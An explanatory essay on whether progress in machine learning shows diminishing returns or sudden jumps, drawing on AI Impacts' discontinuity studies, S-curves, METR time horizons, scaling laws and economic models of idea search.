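# Diminishing returns or sudden jumps: how progress in machine learning unfolds

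## What the question means and how progress is measured

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs improve at a task by fitting themselves to data, whereas older programs followed rules that a person wrote. Forecasters disagree about how the field will progress. Some expect diminishing returns, with researchers making the large gains early and then spending more and more on small ones. Others expect sudden jumps when someone tries an approach that few people were pursuing.

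A hypothetical speech recogniser can illustrate both diminishing returns and sudden jumps. It gets 20 words in every 100 wrong. A large team removes 10 of those errors in the first year of tuning, 5 in the second and 2 or 3 in the third, though it works equally hard each year. Meanwhile, two people elsewhere work on a different method, which starts at 30 errors per 100 words and looks hopeless. But hardly anyone has tuned this method, so easy improvements remain. Three years later it makes 2 errors per 1,000 words, and the large team switches to it.

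A *known direction* is an approach already in use, which people improve with more resources or refinement. A *new region* is a family of approaches that has received little effort so far and differs from known directions in kind, not only in scale or tuning. Diminishing returns and sudden jumps can occur at the same time. In the example, returns diminish within the old method and will soon diminish within the new one, while the field as a whole sees a jump.

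### Three meanings of "Pareto"

Three ideas carry the name of the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, and they have different implications here.

In the *Pareto pattern*, or "80/20 rule", early effort brings most of the gains, and returns diminish with each further unit of effort.

A *Pareto distribution* is a spread of outcomes with a heavy tail, meaning that a few outcomes are much larger than the rest. If *m* is the smallest possible value, the chance that an outcome exceeds *x* is (*m*/*x*)^*a*, so a smaller *a* means a heavier tail. When *a* is about 1.16, the top fifth of outcomes holds four fifths of the total, which is the 80/20 figure. If the value of research ideas followed that curve, about 7 ideas in 100 would be worth more than ten times the smallest, and about 5 in 1,000 more than a hundred times. Somebody who tried ideas in random order would see long runs of minor results and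 occasionally one that outweighed years of them, which suggests that progress would come in jumps.

The same spread of values among ideas can produce either diminishing returns or sudden jumps, depending on the order in which researchers find them. Returns diminish if researchers can recognise the best ideas in advance and pursue them first; otherwise, they make large finds late as well as early.

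A system is on the *Pareto frontier* when no other system does better on one measure without doing worse on another. The existence of a frontier implies neither diminishing returns nor jumps. In *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018) plotted 22 systems for recognising handwritten digits by error and power consumption, and most fell short of the frontier. They argue that a slightly inferior method is worth keeping if it is radically different, because it may push the frontier outwards if the dominant approach stalls.

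### Jumps, trend breaks and steady growth

A *discontinuity*, or jump, is a single advance much larger than the earlier trend predicted. The usual way to measure its size comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has searched the history of technology for such jumps. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example in which a measure stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the jump is one of 95 years. AI Impacts counts jumps of at least ten years as substantial and those of at least 100 years as large. It calls a jump "robust" when a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it.

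Two kinds of event do not count as discontinuities. The first is a return to trend, as when nothing happens for a century and then all the expected progress arrives at once. The second is a measure's first rise above zero, which AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* excludes because every new product would otherwise be an infinite jump.

The size of the jump also depends on which curve we extend. If the 600 units had been growing by a third of a percent a year, which is also 2 units in the first year, the jump would be about 81 years instead of 95.

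A *trend break* is a lasting change in the rate of progress, with or without a jump at the start. Progress in superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, included both a jump and a lasting change. In 1987 a new compound raised the highest known working temperature by the equivalent of 140 years of earlier progress. The rate of improvement rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year around the time of that jump, according to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). One surprising data point is not enough to tell a trend break from a lone jump, and AI Impacts generally starts a new, faster trend only at the third point.

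Steady exponential growth is neither diminishing returns nor a sudden jump. A quantity that doubles every year grows more in the latest year than in all earlier years combined. Each year's growth can therefore feel like a jump, even though extending a straight line on a logarithmic chart would have predicted it.

Fast growth also makes a jump look small when the jump is measured in years of progress at the previous rate. METR, a research non-profit, measures AI systems by their *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that a system completes half the time. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, cite METR's finding that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, a model with a horizon a hundred times longer than its predecessor's would be a jump of less than four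 years. A ten-year jump would require a horizon roughly 145,000 times longer. The absence of ten-year jumps in a field that moves this fast is therefore weak evidence that its progress is smooth.

### Calendar time and inputs

All of this plots progress against time. One can instead plot it against inputs such as computing power ("compute"), data and research effort, and a jump on one chart may not appear on the other. If a company trains a familiar method on a computer ten times larger than anyone had used before, the result may be a jump over time but fit the existing trend against compute. If somebody finds a method that needs a tenth of the compute in a year when budgets fall by the same factor, the trend over time continues and the jump is visible only against compute.

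*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a plan for making advanced AI safe, depends on this distinction. Its "approximate continuity" assumption is that general AI capabilities will scale fairly smoothly with compute, data and research effort, without large jumps relative to those inputs. The paper makes no such assumption about calendar time. If AI systems take over AI research, research effort and capabilities could both surge within months while staying in proportion to each other. AI Impacts similarly says that such a feedback loop is not strictly a discontinuity, since each step is only a little faster than the last, though people living through it might not notice the difference.

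The assumption is easier to check for compute than for research effort, because compute use leaves records, while nobody reliably measures how much thought went into an idea. So someone who believes progress is smooth can nearly always explain a surprising result by saying that more thought went into it than outsiders knew.

### S-curves

A method that improves quickly and then runs into a limit traces an S-curve. The standard form is the logistic function

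*y*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀))),

where *K* is the ceiling and *r* sets the speed. Growth is nearly exponential at first. It is fastest at the inflection point *t*₀, when *y* has reached half of *K*, and slows from there. The function comes from population research, and *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025) lists later uses that run from tumours and epidemics to canals and railways. Well before the inflection point an S-curve and an exponential are almost the same line, so early data can hardly tell them apart.

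A series of S-curves can add up to a smooth exponential trend. Particle accelerators are the classic example. From 1930 onwards, each accelerator technology raised the achievable energy exponentially until it hit a ceiling, and then another technology took over. *Big and Small* (2010) reports that the outer envelope of these curves is itself exponential, rising by a factor of 10^10 in 60 years, or doubling about every 22 months. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' progress in the accelerator record.

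Ge and colleagues proved a related result for technologies that multiply each other's effect. They modelled the combined effect as the product of *k* S-curves, each starting its rise a fixed interval after the one before. Before the first curve reaches its inflection point, the product grows like e^(*kx*), where *x* is time. As each curve flattens, it drops out of the exponent, so the growth rate falls in steps from *k* towards zero. By the time the last curve passes its inflection point, the product has reached at least a quarter of its ceiling, and it then levels off. The middle stretch can look exponential over a short record, but its growth rate is slowly falling. Growth stays exponential, as in the accelerator case, only if people keep adding new curves.

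Ge and colleagues applied this to METR's time horizons, with one component for base language models and another for training that teaches a model to reason step by step before it answers. On data up to November 2025, a single S-curve had its inflection point in June 2025, while the two-component model put the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026. They offered this as a plausible alternative, not a forecast. METR kept adding models until May 2026, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026), who reanalysed the data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the full chart as an exponential increase. That counts against an inflection in June 2025 but does not exclude a later one.

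The early date is partly due to the fitting method. Ge and colleagues fitted the single S-curve to horizons in minutes, so a few recent models with long horizons dominate the error. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives errors of the same proportion equal weight whether the horizon is short or long.

### How the choice of axis creates or hides saturation

Many tests of AI systems report accuracy, which cannot exceed 100%. Gains in accuracy must therefore shrink as a system approaches that limit, however fast its underlying ability is improving. One remedy is to report *log-odds* (the logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate), which have no upper limit.

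| Accuracy | Errors per 1,000 | Gain in percentage points | Log-odds | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | – | 0.0 | – |
| 90% | 100 | 40 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 10 | 9 | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 2.3 |

Progress measured in percentage points has nearly stopped by the last row, though the rate of progress in log-odds has hardly varied. The speech recogniser at the start of this section is similar. Its yearly gains fell from 10 errors to 5 and then to 2 or 3, even though its error rate halved every year.

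*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) cites shrinking yearly gains on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, as evidence of diminishing returns. It reports that these gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But a 3.6-point gain is an increase of about 0.14 units of log-odds from 50% to 53.6%, and about 0.64 from 92% to 95.6%, so the shrinking gains alone cannot show whether progress slowed.

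Log-odds can mislead too. If a few entries in a test's answer key are wrong, even a perfect system scores below 100%, and scores plotted in log-odds level off because of the errors in the test, not because progress has slowed.

METR's time horizon has no ceiling, since tasks can always be longer. In METR's model, the log-odds that a system succeeds at a task equal α − β log₂(*t*), where *t* is the time a person needs, α is the system's ability and β is how fast success falls off as tasks lengthen. The 50% horizon is the *t* at which this expression is zero, so log₂(*t*) = α/β. If β is the same for all systems, every increase of β in ability doubles the horizon. Exponential growth in hours and linear growth in log-odds therefore describe the same record, and one looks more alarming than the other only because of the scale.

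The model also assumes that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated the curve from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty barely increased with length for tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes and stayed close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

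### Scaling laws and compute-equivalent gain

A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from the compute, data or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) used to train it. For compute, a common form is

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* · *C*^(−*b*),

where *L* is the error and *C* the compute. *E* is the *irreducible loss*, the error that remains however many resources one adds. The *scaling exponent* *b* says how fast the rest of the error falls. With *b* at 0.05, a value picked for illustration, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the reducible error, and the next tenfold increase removes 11% of what is left. A scaling law of this form is the Pareto pattern in exact terms, since each further unit of compute buys less than the one before.

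Researchers compare a better method with more compute using the *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which the method cuts the compute needed for the same performance. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) set out the calculation in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Researchers train a model with compute *C* and measure its performance with and without the method. They then estimate the compute *C′* that the model would need to reach the improved score without the method. The gain is *C′*/*C*, so it is 5 if the model would need five times the compute. Under the illustrative scaling law above, a gain of 5 removes only about 8% of the reducible error, so the same advance can sound large or small depending on which figure its inventors report.

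The gain also depends on the test. Davidson and colleagues estimated that InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained further on human examples and preferences, had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions and no gain on many other language benchmarks. The gain can also depend on scale. For example, prompting a model to think step by step typically helps larger models more. A method whose compute-equivalent gain grows with the compute used is a *scale-dependent innovation*, and a trial on a small model will understate its gain at larger scales.

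### Where a new region begins

None of these measures settles which approaches count as new. One can describe the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as a new architecture that displaced the older LSTM networks or as another neural network. That choice determines whether the same few years of history count as a leap to a new approach or a refinement of a known one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* takes the middle position that a radically different technique may stay within the existing paradigm and still follow its own scaling law, as transformers did next to LSTMs. Ge and colleagues treat reasoning as a technology separate from base models, while others might see it as one more round of training on the same network.

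The border is a matter of judgement, which hindsight can easily distort. Anyone who labels approaches after learning which ones succeeded will tend to find that the breakthroughs came from new regions, because success makes an approach look different in kind. It is safer to base the label on what people knew beforehand, such as how few researchers were working on an approach and how much of the existing machinery it would have replaced.

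## What theories of search predict

Economists who study innovation often model research as repeated draws from a pool of ideas. Each draw is an idea that somebody tries, and its value depends partly on luck. People use only the best idea found so far, so the state of the art improves only when a new draw is better.

### Why records become rarer

Suppose researchers have tried *n* ideas, all drawn independently from the same pool. Each is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the latest one is a record is 1/*n*, whatever the spread of values. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, compares this to weather in an unchanging climate, where the chance that the *n*th day is the hottest so far is 1/*n*. He also proves that when *n* is large, the chance that the next draw beats the current best is 1/*n* times a random factor that averages one and reflects how lucky the current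 record was.

Adding up these chances gives the expected number of records in *n* draws, which is the harmonic number

*H*(*n*) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*.

The first 100 draws produce about 5.2 records, the next 900 about 2.3, and the next 9,000 another 2.3. Records become rarer because each one is harder to beat than the last, even if the pool is not being depleted.

The size of a record depends on the tail of the distribution, which describes how quickly very high values become less likely. With an exponential tail, the chance that an idea is worth more than *x* is e^(−*x*/*μ*), where *μ* is the average value. A draw that beats the record beats it by *μ* on average, however high the record is. If *μ* is 1, the *n*th draw has a 1/*n* chance of setting a record, and a new record adds 1 on average, so the expected best value is also *H*(*n*). It is about 5.2 after 100 draws, 7.5 after 1,000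 and 9.8 after 10,000, so each tenfold increase in draws adds about 2.3.

With a Pareto tail, the likely ratio of a new record to the old one does not depend on how high the old record was. The best value in *n* draws grows in proportion to *n*^(1/*a*), where *a* is the Pareto exponent, so ten times as many draws multiplies it by 10^(1/*a*). That factor is 3.2 if *a* is 2, and 7.3 if *a* is 1.16, the value behind the 80/20 rule. When *a* is 1.16, half of all records beat the previous one by less than 82%, but about 7 in 100 are at least ten times the previous one.

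Jones works out how the best value grows for several other distributions:

| Distribution of values | Best of *n* draws grows like | Effect of ten times as many draws |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto | *n*^(1/*a*) | multiplies the best by a constant |
| Lognormal | e^√(log *n*) | multiplies it by a slowly shrinking factor |
| Exponential | log *n* | adds a constant |
| Normal | √(log *n*) | adds a slowly shrinking amount |
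| Gompertz (used for human lifespans) | log(log *n*) | adds an amount that shrinks faster |

Even a Pareto tail gives diminishing returns on average if *a* is above 1. With *a* at 2, the best value grows roughly as the square root of the number of draws. It doubles between 100 and 400 draws, and rising by the same amount again takes until about 900. Diminishing returns are therefore little evidence against a large jump.

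### Kortum's large ideas and Jones's small ones

*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) uses this kind of model to explain a puzzle in American industry. Research employment had risen sharply over forty years, yet the number of patents and the rate of productivity growth had stayed roughly constant. In the model, an idea earns a patent only if it beats the best existing technique for making some product. As techniques improve, it takes more draws to beat them, so a growing number of researchers produces a constant flow of patents.

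For productivity to grow steadily on a constant flow of patents, the average patent must always raise it by the same percentage. In *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, an earlier version of the paper, Kortum (1994) shows that this requires values to follow a Pareto distribution. Productivity then grows at the growth rate of the total stock of past research divided by the Pareto exponent, *a*. If the stock grows by 4% a year and *a* is 2, productivity grows by 2% a year. With a fixed number of researchers, the stock would grow by a smaller percentage every year and productivity growth would fade. Steady progress in this model therefore requires ever more research effort to offset diminishing returns.

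In Jones's model, growth does not need such a heavy tail. He treats ideas as recipes. Each of *N* ingredients is either in a recipe or out of it, so there are 2^*N* possible recipes: 1,024 with ten ingredients, about a million with 20 and about a billion with 30. Each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes, which, with an exponential tail of mean 1, adds about 0.69 to the expected value of the best one. So if the number of ingredients grows by a constant percentage each year, the value of the best recipe does too.

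Both models produce exponential growth, but the size of their jumps differs. Jones calls the ideas in Kortum's model "large" because each is on average a proportional improvement. He calls those in the combinatorial model "small" because the average gap between the best recipe and the runner-up stays the same in absolute terms, so it shrinks as a percentage. Growth in the combinatorial model therefore relies on a rapidly rising number of modest improvements. A field that worked like this would progress more and more smoothly.

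Jones tested the models against patent counts. Kortum had pointed out that American inventors received around 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. In 2019 they received 186,000, and the total including foreign inventors was 390,000. Jones calculates that under Kortum's model, this rise should have made the economy grow eight times faster, which did not happen. Changes in patent law could explain some of the increase, so he also looked at "breakthrough" patents, which differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones. Their number rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century, though it was fairly flat from 1950 to 1980.

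This favours small ideas for the economy as a whole, but it is weak evidence about any one field. Both models average over a great many products, so a jump in one product disappears in the total. Patent counts also leave out how much each patent improved on the last.

Another difficulty is that nobody can test a billion recipes. Jones recounts a remark attributed to the economist George Akerlof that most combinations are like "chicken ice cream". Jones replies that people can discard these at a glance, much as chess grandmasters ignore most legal moves. That reply is less convincing when judging an idea requires an expensive experiment, as it often does in machine learning.

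### How a better region can look worse

Now suppose there are two pools of ideas instead of one, both with exponential tails. The first is an established approach whose ideas have an average value of 1, and researchers have tried 1,000 of them. The second is a neglected approach whose ideas have an average value of 2, and almost nobody has tried any.

| Draws | Expected best, established approach (mean 1) | Expected best, neglected approach (mean 2) |
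|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| 24 | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 10.4 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 15.0 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 19.6 |

The neglected approach does better at equal effort, reaching 5.9 after ten draws, while the established approach had reached 2.9 after its first ten. It would still seem inferior to anyone who compared the best results so far, because the established approach now stands at 7.5. The neglected approach passes 7.5 after about 24 draws and 9.8 after about 75, while the established approach needs 10,000 draws to reach 9.8.

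Those figures are averages, and luck matters a lot in a small sample. If the record stands at 7.5, each draw from the neglected approach has roughly a 1 in 42 chance of beating it. Beating the record takes more than 29 draws half the time. A team that gives up after ten ideas will miss the better approach about four times in five.

The first idea from the neglected approach to beat the record does so by 2 on average. To gain that much, the established approach would need to try about 6,400 more ideas, which would take 64 years at 100 ideas a year. A straight-line extrapolation of its latest rate of progress, about 0.1 a year, gives 20 years instead. Both figures exceed the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity, though the state of the art has improved by only about a quarter.

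The example assumes that the neglected approach is better, and people may have neglected it because it is not. But the conclusion can hold even if most neglected approaches are not good. Suppose there are ten of them, nine with a mean of 0.5 and one with a mean of 2. Trying ten ideas in each takes 100 draws, which would have raised the established approach's expected best by only about 0.1. The average of ten ideas would usually be enough to identify the good approach, even if none of the ten set a record, and about 42 more draws would then bring a gain of about 2. Exploration is worthwhile here because each draw takes little effort and researchers can measure the value of their failures. The case for it would be much weaker if each draw took a year of work or if all failures looked alike.

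### Rugged landscapes

Independent draws are a poor description of much research. A small change to a good method usually gives another fairly good method, so researchers look near what already works. Jones leaves this kind of correlation for later work, but biologists had already studied it in models of evolution. In these models, each possible design is a point on a landscape, the height at that point is the design's quality, or "fitness", and designs that differ in one part are neighbours.

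The standard version is the *NK model*. *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes* (Kauffman and Weinberger, 1989) describes a system with *N* parts, each of which can be in one of several states. Each part's contribution to fitness depends on its own state and the states of *K* other parts. With two states per part, there are 2^(*K*+1) combinations for each part, and the model assigns each combination a random contribution between 0 and 1.

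If *K* is 0, each part can be improved separately, and the landscape has a single peak that can always be reached by changing one part at a time and keeping each improvement. As *K* rises, a change that improves one part can make others worse, and the landscape develops many peaks. When *K* reaches its maximum of *N* − 1, changing a single part alters every contribution, so a design's fitness is unrelated to that of its neighbours.

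Kauffman and Levin (1987) had earlier analysed that extreme case in *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*. With two states per part, a design is a local peak if it is better than all *N* of its neighbours, which happens with probability 1/(*N* + 1). A system of 20 parts therefore has about a million designs and about 50,000 local peaks. Someone who starts from the worst design and accepts any improvement gets stuck after only about four steps on average. Someone who always picks the best neighbour gets stuck after fewer than two. In many of these systems, adding parts also lowers the peaks that such a search can reach towards the average quality of all designs.

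A searcher can escape a local peak by changing many parts at once. Kauffman and Levin compare this to moving about the Alps, where a one-metre step barely changes the altitude but a 50-kilometre move could end at any altitude. Long jumps are therefore independent draws, and improvements become rarer as the search continues. They estimate that the waiting time doubles after each improvement, so ten improvements take about 1,000 rounds of trials. In a test on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, the search found about 0.8 improvements for each doubling of the number of rounds. Their estimate implies one improvement per doubling, and the exact theory of records for independent draws implies about 0.7.

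They also tried intermediate distances on landscapes where neighbouring designs are similar. Changing one part at a time brought quick gains but stalled after about 60 steps. Changing two or three parts at a time kept finding improvements for longer. Changing four was slower than changing three, and very long jumps were slower still because they discarded what had been learnt about where the good designs lay. They conclude that an efficient search should range widely at first and make small changes later.

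A successful long jump can also make further improvements possible. *Simulating short- and long-term evolutionary dynamics on rugged landscapes* (2021) found that simulated populations on NK landscapes waited a long time for a beneficial inversion, a mutation that reverses a stretch of the genome. When one arrived, it set off a burst of further improvements. On a chart of progress, this would appear as a jump followed by a period of faster growth and then another plateau.

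In machine learning, tuning one component of a known method resembles a local step, while replacing the architecture, data and training method together resembles a long jump. This comparison makes jumps more plausible where components work well only in combination. But nobody has measured how rugged the landscape of machine-learning methods is, and if it is smooth, repeated tuning would eventually reach any method that a jump could.

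### Exploration, exploitation and novelty

Researchers who study organisations have long examined the trade-off between searching widely and improving locally. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), the organisation theorist James March distinguished *exploration*, the search for new possibilities, from *exploitation*, the refinement of what is already known. Exploitation produces results sooner and more reliably, so organisations that learn from their results tend to drift towards it, which helps them in the short run but can eventually ruin them.

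March illustrated this with a simulated organisation that has a shared code of beliefs about the world. Members start with their own beliefs and gradually adopt the code, while the code changes to match the beliefs of members who are more accurate than it is. When members learn quickly, everyone soon agrees, and there is little time for correct dissenting beliefs to enter the code. Slower learners keep their differences for longer, and the organisation's beliefs end up more accurate.

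He also argued that an organisation trying to finish first among many rivals needs a wide spread of possible outcomes as well as a high average, because the winner will come from the upper tail. Refining a known method often raises the average but narrows the spread. So when many teams compete and the rewards go mostly to the best result, each team has some reason to gamble, even though its gamble will probably fail.

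In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested what happens when a search ignores its goal. They evolved controllers for simulated robots in a maze. The usual method rewarded robots for finishing close to the exit, which in a hard maze drew them into dead ends that were near the exit in a straight line. Lehman and Stanley's *novelty search* instead rewarded robots for finishing somewhere that earlier robots had not. It found a way through the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 of 40 for the usual method.

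Benchmarks can mislead researchers in the same way. The neglected approach in the two-region example starts with a worse score, so a field that funds whatever scores best today will abandon it. However, novelty search had two advantages in the maze that researchers lack. Each trial took so little computation that it could run thousands, and the walls limited how many new places there were to visit. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could keep finding new places outside the maze, and they rarely reached the exit. The space of possible machine-learning methods is also unbounded, so novelty alone is a poor guide to it. The experiment still supports keeping some effort on approaches whose current scores are low.

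### Large lumps or many small pieces

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson debated similar questions about the future of AI on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. Yudkowsky argued that a few deep insights could carry one project far ahead of the others, especially if its system then began to improve itself. Hanson replied that innovation mostly comes in many small pieces. He argued that a capable system would need a lot of accumulated knowledge and many separate tools, so no single team would be likely to leap ahead.

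Yudkowsky's main precedent for a sudden jump is human evolution. A human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout, yet only humans build cities and spacecraft. If a modest change in design made that much difference once, a modest change to an AI system might too.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, answers this in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Evolution was selecting for survival and reproduction, and chimpanzees were under little pressure to become good at technology, whereas AI developers are deliberately trying to make their systems useful. If evolution had selected for engineering ability all along, it might have produced passable engineers much earlier. Humans also build on what earlier generations learnt, so the gap between a city and a chimpanzee's tools is partly due to thousands of years of accumulated culture. The human case is evidence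 that modest differences in design can lead to large differences in outcome, but it is only one case, and evolution's search was nothing like a research programme.

In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?* (2018), Hanson noted that the spread of citations among papers looks much the same from field to field, which gives little reason to expect AI research to be unusually lumpy. This is useful evidence, though citations measure attention more directly than improvement. The similarity between fields also doesn't show how lumpy research is in general.

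Most innovations can be small even if most progress comes from a few large ones. Under a Pareto distribution with *a* = 1.16, the top 1% of ideas accounts for about 53% of the total value, compared with about 6% under an exponential distribution. Most innovations would be small in either case, so supporting Hanson's view requires evidence about how much of the total gain came from the largest ones. The view does get some support from the fact that many improvements can be combined. A system that adds up hundreds of separate gains will progress more smoothly than one that keeps only the best idea so far, unless the distribution of gains has a very heavy tail.

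Christiano's own case for smooth progress is more general. If many people are trying to build something valuable, and a slightly worse version would be easier to build and almost as valuable, somebody will usually build the worse version first. We should therefore expect to see an AI system that nearly transforms the economy before we see one that does.

This argument is persuasive where many teams are competing and quality varies continuously with effort. It is less persuasive for a new region, which by definition has received little effort. In the two-region example, slightly worse versions of the winning idea may well have come first, but they scored below the established approach, so nobody had a reason to use them. They would not appear on a chart of the state of the art until one scored above 7.5. The argument is also weaker if a system needs several components at once, since having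 only half of them may be worth almost nothing. Christiano can reply that valuable areas rarely stay neglected for long. The dispute therefore depends partly on facts about how widely researchers search and how much a near miss is worth compared with a success.

### The gaps between records

*Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) shows that in the simplest sampling models, if people make attempts at a constant rate, the gaps between records should grow by a factor of about *e*, or 2.7, each time. For example, if the current record is at the edge of the top 10% of possible results, beating it takes about ten attempts. The new record will lie somewhere in that top 10%, on average at the edge of the top 5%, and beating it will take about 20. This suggests that the gaps double, as Kauffman and Levin estimated, but an occasional lucky record that is very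 hard to beat raises the long-run factor to *e*.

At that pace, if the first gap between records is one month, the tenth is about 8,100 months, or 675 years. The shape of the distribution doesn't affect these gaps, because they depend only on how the results rank against each other. A Pareto tail would make the records larger but no more frequent.

Real records do not follow this pattern. Erdil and Sevilla examined machine-learning benchmarks and *speedruns*, in which players try to finish a video game as fast as possible. The gaps between successive records were either constant or grew slowly, at most linearly. Their longest benchmark series had 14 successive best results. Independent draws would be expected to produce that many only after about 675,000 attempts. They consider the mismatch too obvious to need a statistical test.

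Jones's recipe model can avoid the problem because the number of draws need not grow at a constant rate. Each new ingredient doubles the number of possible recipes. If researchers add ingredients steadily, records also arrive steadily, about one for every 1.4 new ingredients. If the number of ingredients grows exponentially, as in Jones's full model, records arrive faster and faster.

Erdil and Sevilla doubt that record-breaking works this way. They point out that one can fit any series of records by choosing both the tail of the distribution and the rate of sampling, so the model explains little. This is a strong objection to using a sampling model to predict when the next advance will come. It is a weaker objection to the two-region example, which counts draws rather than years, although the conversion into 64 years of progress did assume a constant 100 draws a year.

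Models of independent draws leave out what researchers learn from each success. If every new record improves the pool from which the next attempts come, the gaps between records can stay short without a huge increase in the number of attempts. Kortum's 1994 paper suggests such an extension, in which successful research creates general knowledge that shifts the distribution of undiscovered techniques. A new region would also shorten the gaps at first, since its better ideas can easily beat the existing record.

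Independent counts of attempts could help distinguish these explanations. If a benchmark's record is broken every six months and sampling from a fixed pool fully explains that pace, the cumulative number of attempts must grow by a factor of *e* every six months, or about 7.4 every year. Slower growth would mean that researchers were drawing from a better pool.

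## How often other technologies jumped

Models of search explain how jumps can happen, but finding out how often they happen requires historical evidence. AI Impacts examined the records of other technologies, from pyramids to superconductors, to see how often one had suddenly jumped far ahead of its earlier trend.

### How AI Impacts looked for jumps

From 2015 to 2019, AI Impacts collected about ninety technologies or trends that might have jumped. Its researchers asked for suggestions on Facebook and Quora and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. They also offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples, according to Discover magazine.

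They then looked for historical data on measures that each suggestion might have affected. This data was often hard to find, and around fifty suggestions remain unexamined or unfinished. The completed cases cover about 21 areas and 38 trends (37 by another AI Impacts count). There are more trends than areas because one area can have several measures. For example, ship size can be measured by weight or cargo capacity.

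The researchers measured each gain by how many years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. They calculated that rate as the average between two past records rather than from a line fitted through all the points, and they assumed linear or exponential growth unless the data clearly followed some other curve. They called a jump "large" if it equaled at least 100 years of earlier progress, and "robust" only if it clearly departed from the earlier trend, which rules out most jumps in short or erratic data series.

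Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that ten events produced large, robust jumps. Another five produced robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years, including the 1956 flight of the Fairey Delta 2, an experimental jet that was 19 years ahead of the trend in airspeed. Another 48 events put a trend at least ten years ahead of its expected course, and often more than a hundred, but the earlier data were too unclear for this to be remarkable. AI Impacts sometimes combines these last two groups into 53 "smaller or less robust" events. Some of the 63 events affected several measures, so they produced 88 jumps in total, in 20 of the 38 trends.

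These are the ten large, robust ones:

| Event | Date | Measure | Jump in years (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | 8,500 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
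| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a ceramic | 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

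Several famous inventions are missing from the list. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in cotton cleaned per worker, but the data are poor. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, and may have been little more effective than the previous drug, though much less unpleasant to take. Neither of the two AI trends, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, contained a jump equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

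Large, robust jumps occurred in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. On average, they accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress, so most progress came in other ways, even though AI Impacts had assembled the sample by looking for jumps.

### Four cases in numbers

Superconductors are the simplest case. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* treats progress up to 1986 as a straight line. The record temperature rose from about 4 kelvin in 1911 to 35 in 1986, or 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987, a new ceramic reached 93 kelvin. That gain of 58 kelvin would have taken 141 years at the old rate, so the record was 140 years ahead of the trend.

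The faster progress that followed did not last long at normal pressure. The record reached 133 kelvin in 1993 and stayed there until 2026, when researchers in Texas reached 151, according to Sabine's Newsletter. That rise averages about 0.5 kelvin a year since 1993, close to the rate before the jump. AI Impacts gives a higher rate for later progress, 5.7 kelvin a year, because its data include hydrogen sulphide, which superconducts at higher temperatures but only under very high pressure.

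The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, averaged 106 knots and broke a speed record held by steamships. The fastest liners had gone from an average of 11 knots in 1841 to 26 in 1909, gaining about 0.22 knots a year. At that rate, liners would have needed 361 years to gain the other 80 knots. About ten years had passed, so AI Impacts puts the jump at 351 years of progress.

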